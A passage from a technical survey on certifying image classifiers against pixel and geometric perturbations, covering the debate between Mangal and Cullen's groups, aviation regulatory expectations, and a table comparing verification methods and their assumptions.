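Mangal and colleagues defend certification for pixel balls as a minimum requirement for security-critical systems. They argue that nobody can give a general definition of when two pictures look alike. A second network could be used to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A ball is precisely defined, and a proof about it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. They acknowledge that rotations do not form a ball, but point out that verifiers for rotations limit the angle and then reuse the same techniques.

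Cullen and colleagues reply that certificates may create false confidence. Someone told that a model has a guarantee may omit other protections, even though a guarantee for pixel changes is unlikely to cover rotations or translations. They add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where failures cannot occur, and recommend showing them only to trusted users.

Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system rejects every image without a certificate, no image it accepts is adversarial. Cullen and colleagues say that adversarial images can have certificates. Both are right, because the proof assumes that the attacker stayed within the certified distance of the original image. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change within that distance, but they object that a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

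This objection has less force against a certificate for camera tilt. An engineer can measure how far a mounting bracket lets the camera move and choose the parameter range to match, but has no comparable way to measure how much an attacker could change the pixels. This advantage depends on the parameters having a physical meaning, so it is greatest for angles and distances and mostly absent for unnamed latent dimensions. Measuring the range also does not make T a faithful model of the camera.

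Mangal and colleagues favour training networks for certification because proofs for other networks can take minutes per image. They cite a theorem that an accurate, easily certified function exists if differently labelled images are far enough apart, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it. On Tiny ImageNet, certified geometric training left accuracy too low for most uses. An ordinary network with a lower certified rate may well be the safer choice if it has been tested extensively on real photographs.

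### Robustness evidence in aviation

Aviation regulators have begun to describe the evidence they expect. The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for separate verification of the trained model and the version that runs on the target hardware, including evidence that each is stable and robust. This distinction corresponds to the gap between a real-number proof and a running program. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap from the same year favours gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses. Durand and colleagues cite both documents as their reason for choosing a runway classifier that only advises the pilot. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

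A benchmark that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition gives a practical example of such evidence. Its networks predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties to be verified include robustness to changes of 5% to 40% in selected sensor readings, monotonicity (the prediction must move in the expected direction as a reading changes), and limits on the output for given ranges of inputs. The company calls assessing correctness and robustness a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions.

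For a camera, a certified range of rotations would be one item in such a file. The applicant would also have to show that the range matches the operating conditions and that the transformation matches the camera. The table lists what each method certifies and the main assumption needed to apply the result to real inputs. "Deterministic" means free of sampling error, assuming exact arithmetic and correct code.

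| Method | Set certified | Kind of guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | Rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared versions of an image, with contrast and brightness changes | Deterministic | Real changes follow the chosen interpolation and padding |
| Piecewise-linear bounds and Super-DeepG | Geometric changes to an image | Deterministic | As for DeepG, and the Lipschitz constant is large enough |
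| Fast Geometric Verifier with certified training | The same kinds of change as DeepG | Deterministic | As for DeepG |
| TSS | Rotation, scaling, blur, brightness and similar changes | Probabilistic, for a classifier that votes | The deployed system votes in the same way |
| Semantify-NN and related tools | Changes of colour, brightness or angle, patches and blur | Deterministic | The extra layers reproduce or enclose the real change |
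| 3DCertify | Rotated, sheared, twisted or tapered point clouds | Deterministic | The sensor would record the same points after the change |
| Homographies | Views from a turned or moved camera | Deterministic | Known lens, correct padding and, for movement, a flat scene |
| Rendered scenes | Images of a scene model over a range of camera poses | Deterministic | The model matches the real scene |
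| GenProve | Images along a line in latent space | Deterministic, including limits on the share of the line | The decoder draws the real change |
| Learned weather and style changes | Images from a ball or box in latent space | Deterministic or probabilistic | Some generated image is close enough to each real one |
| Deformation fields | All displacements within limits on size and smoothness | Deterministic | Real distortions stay within both limits |
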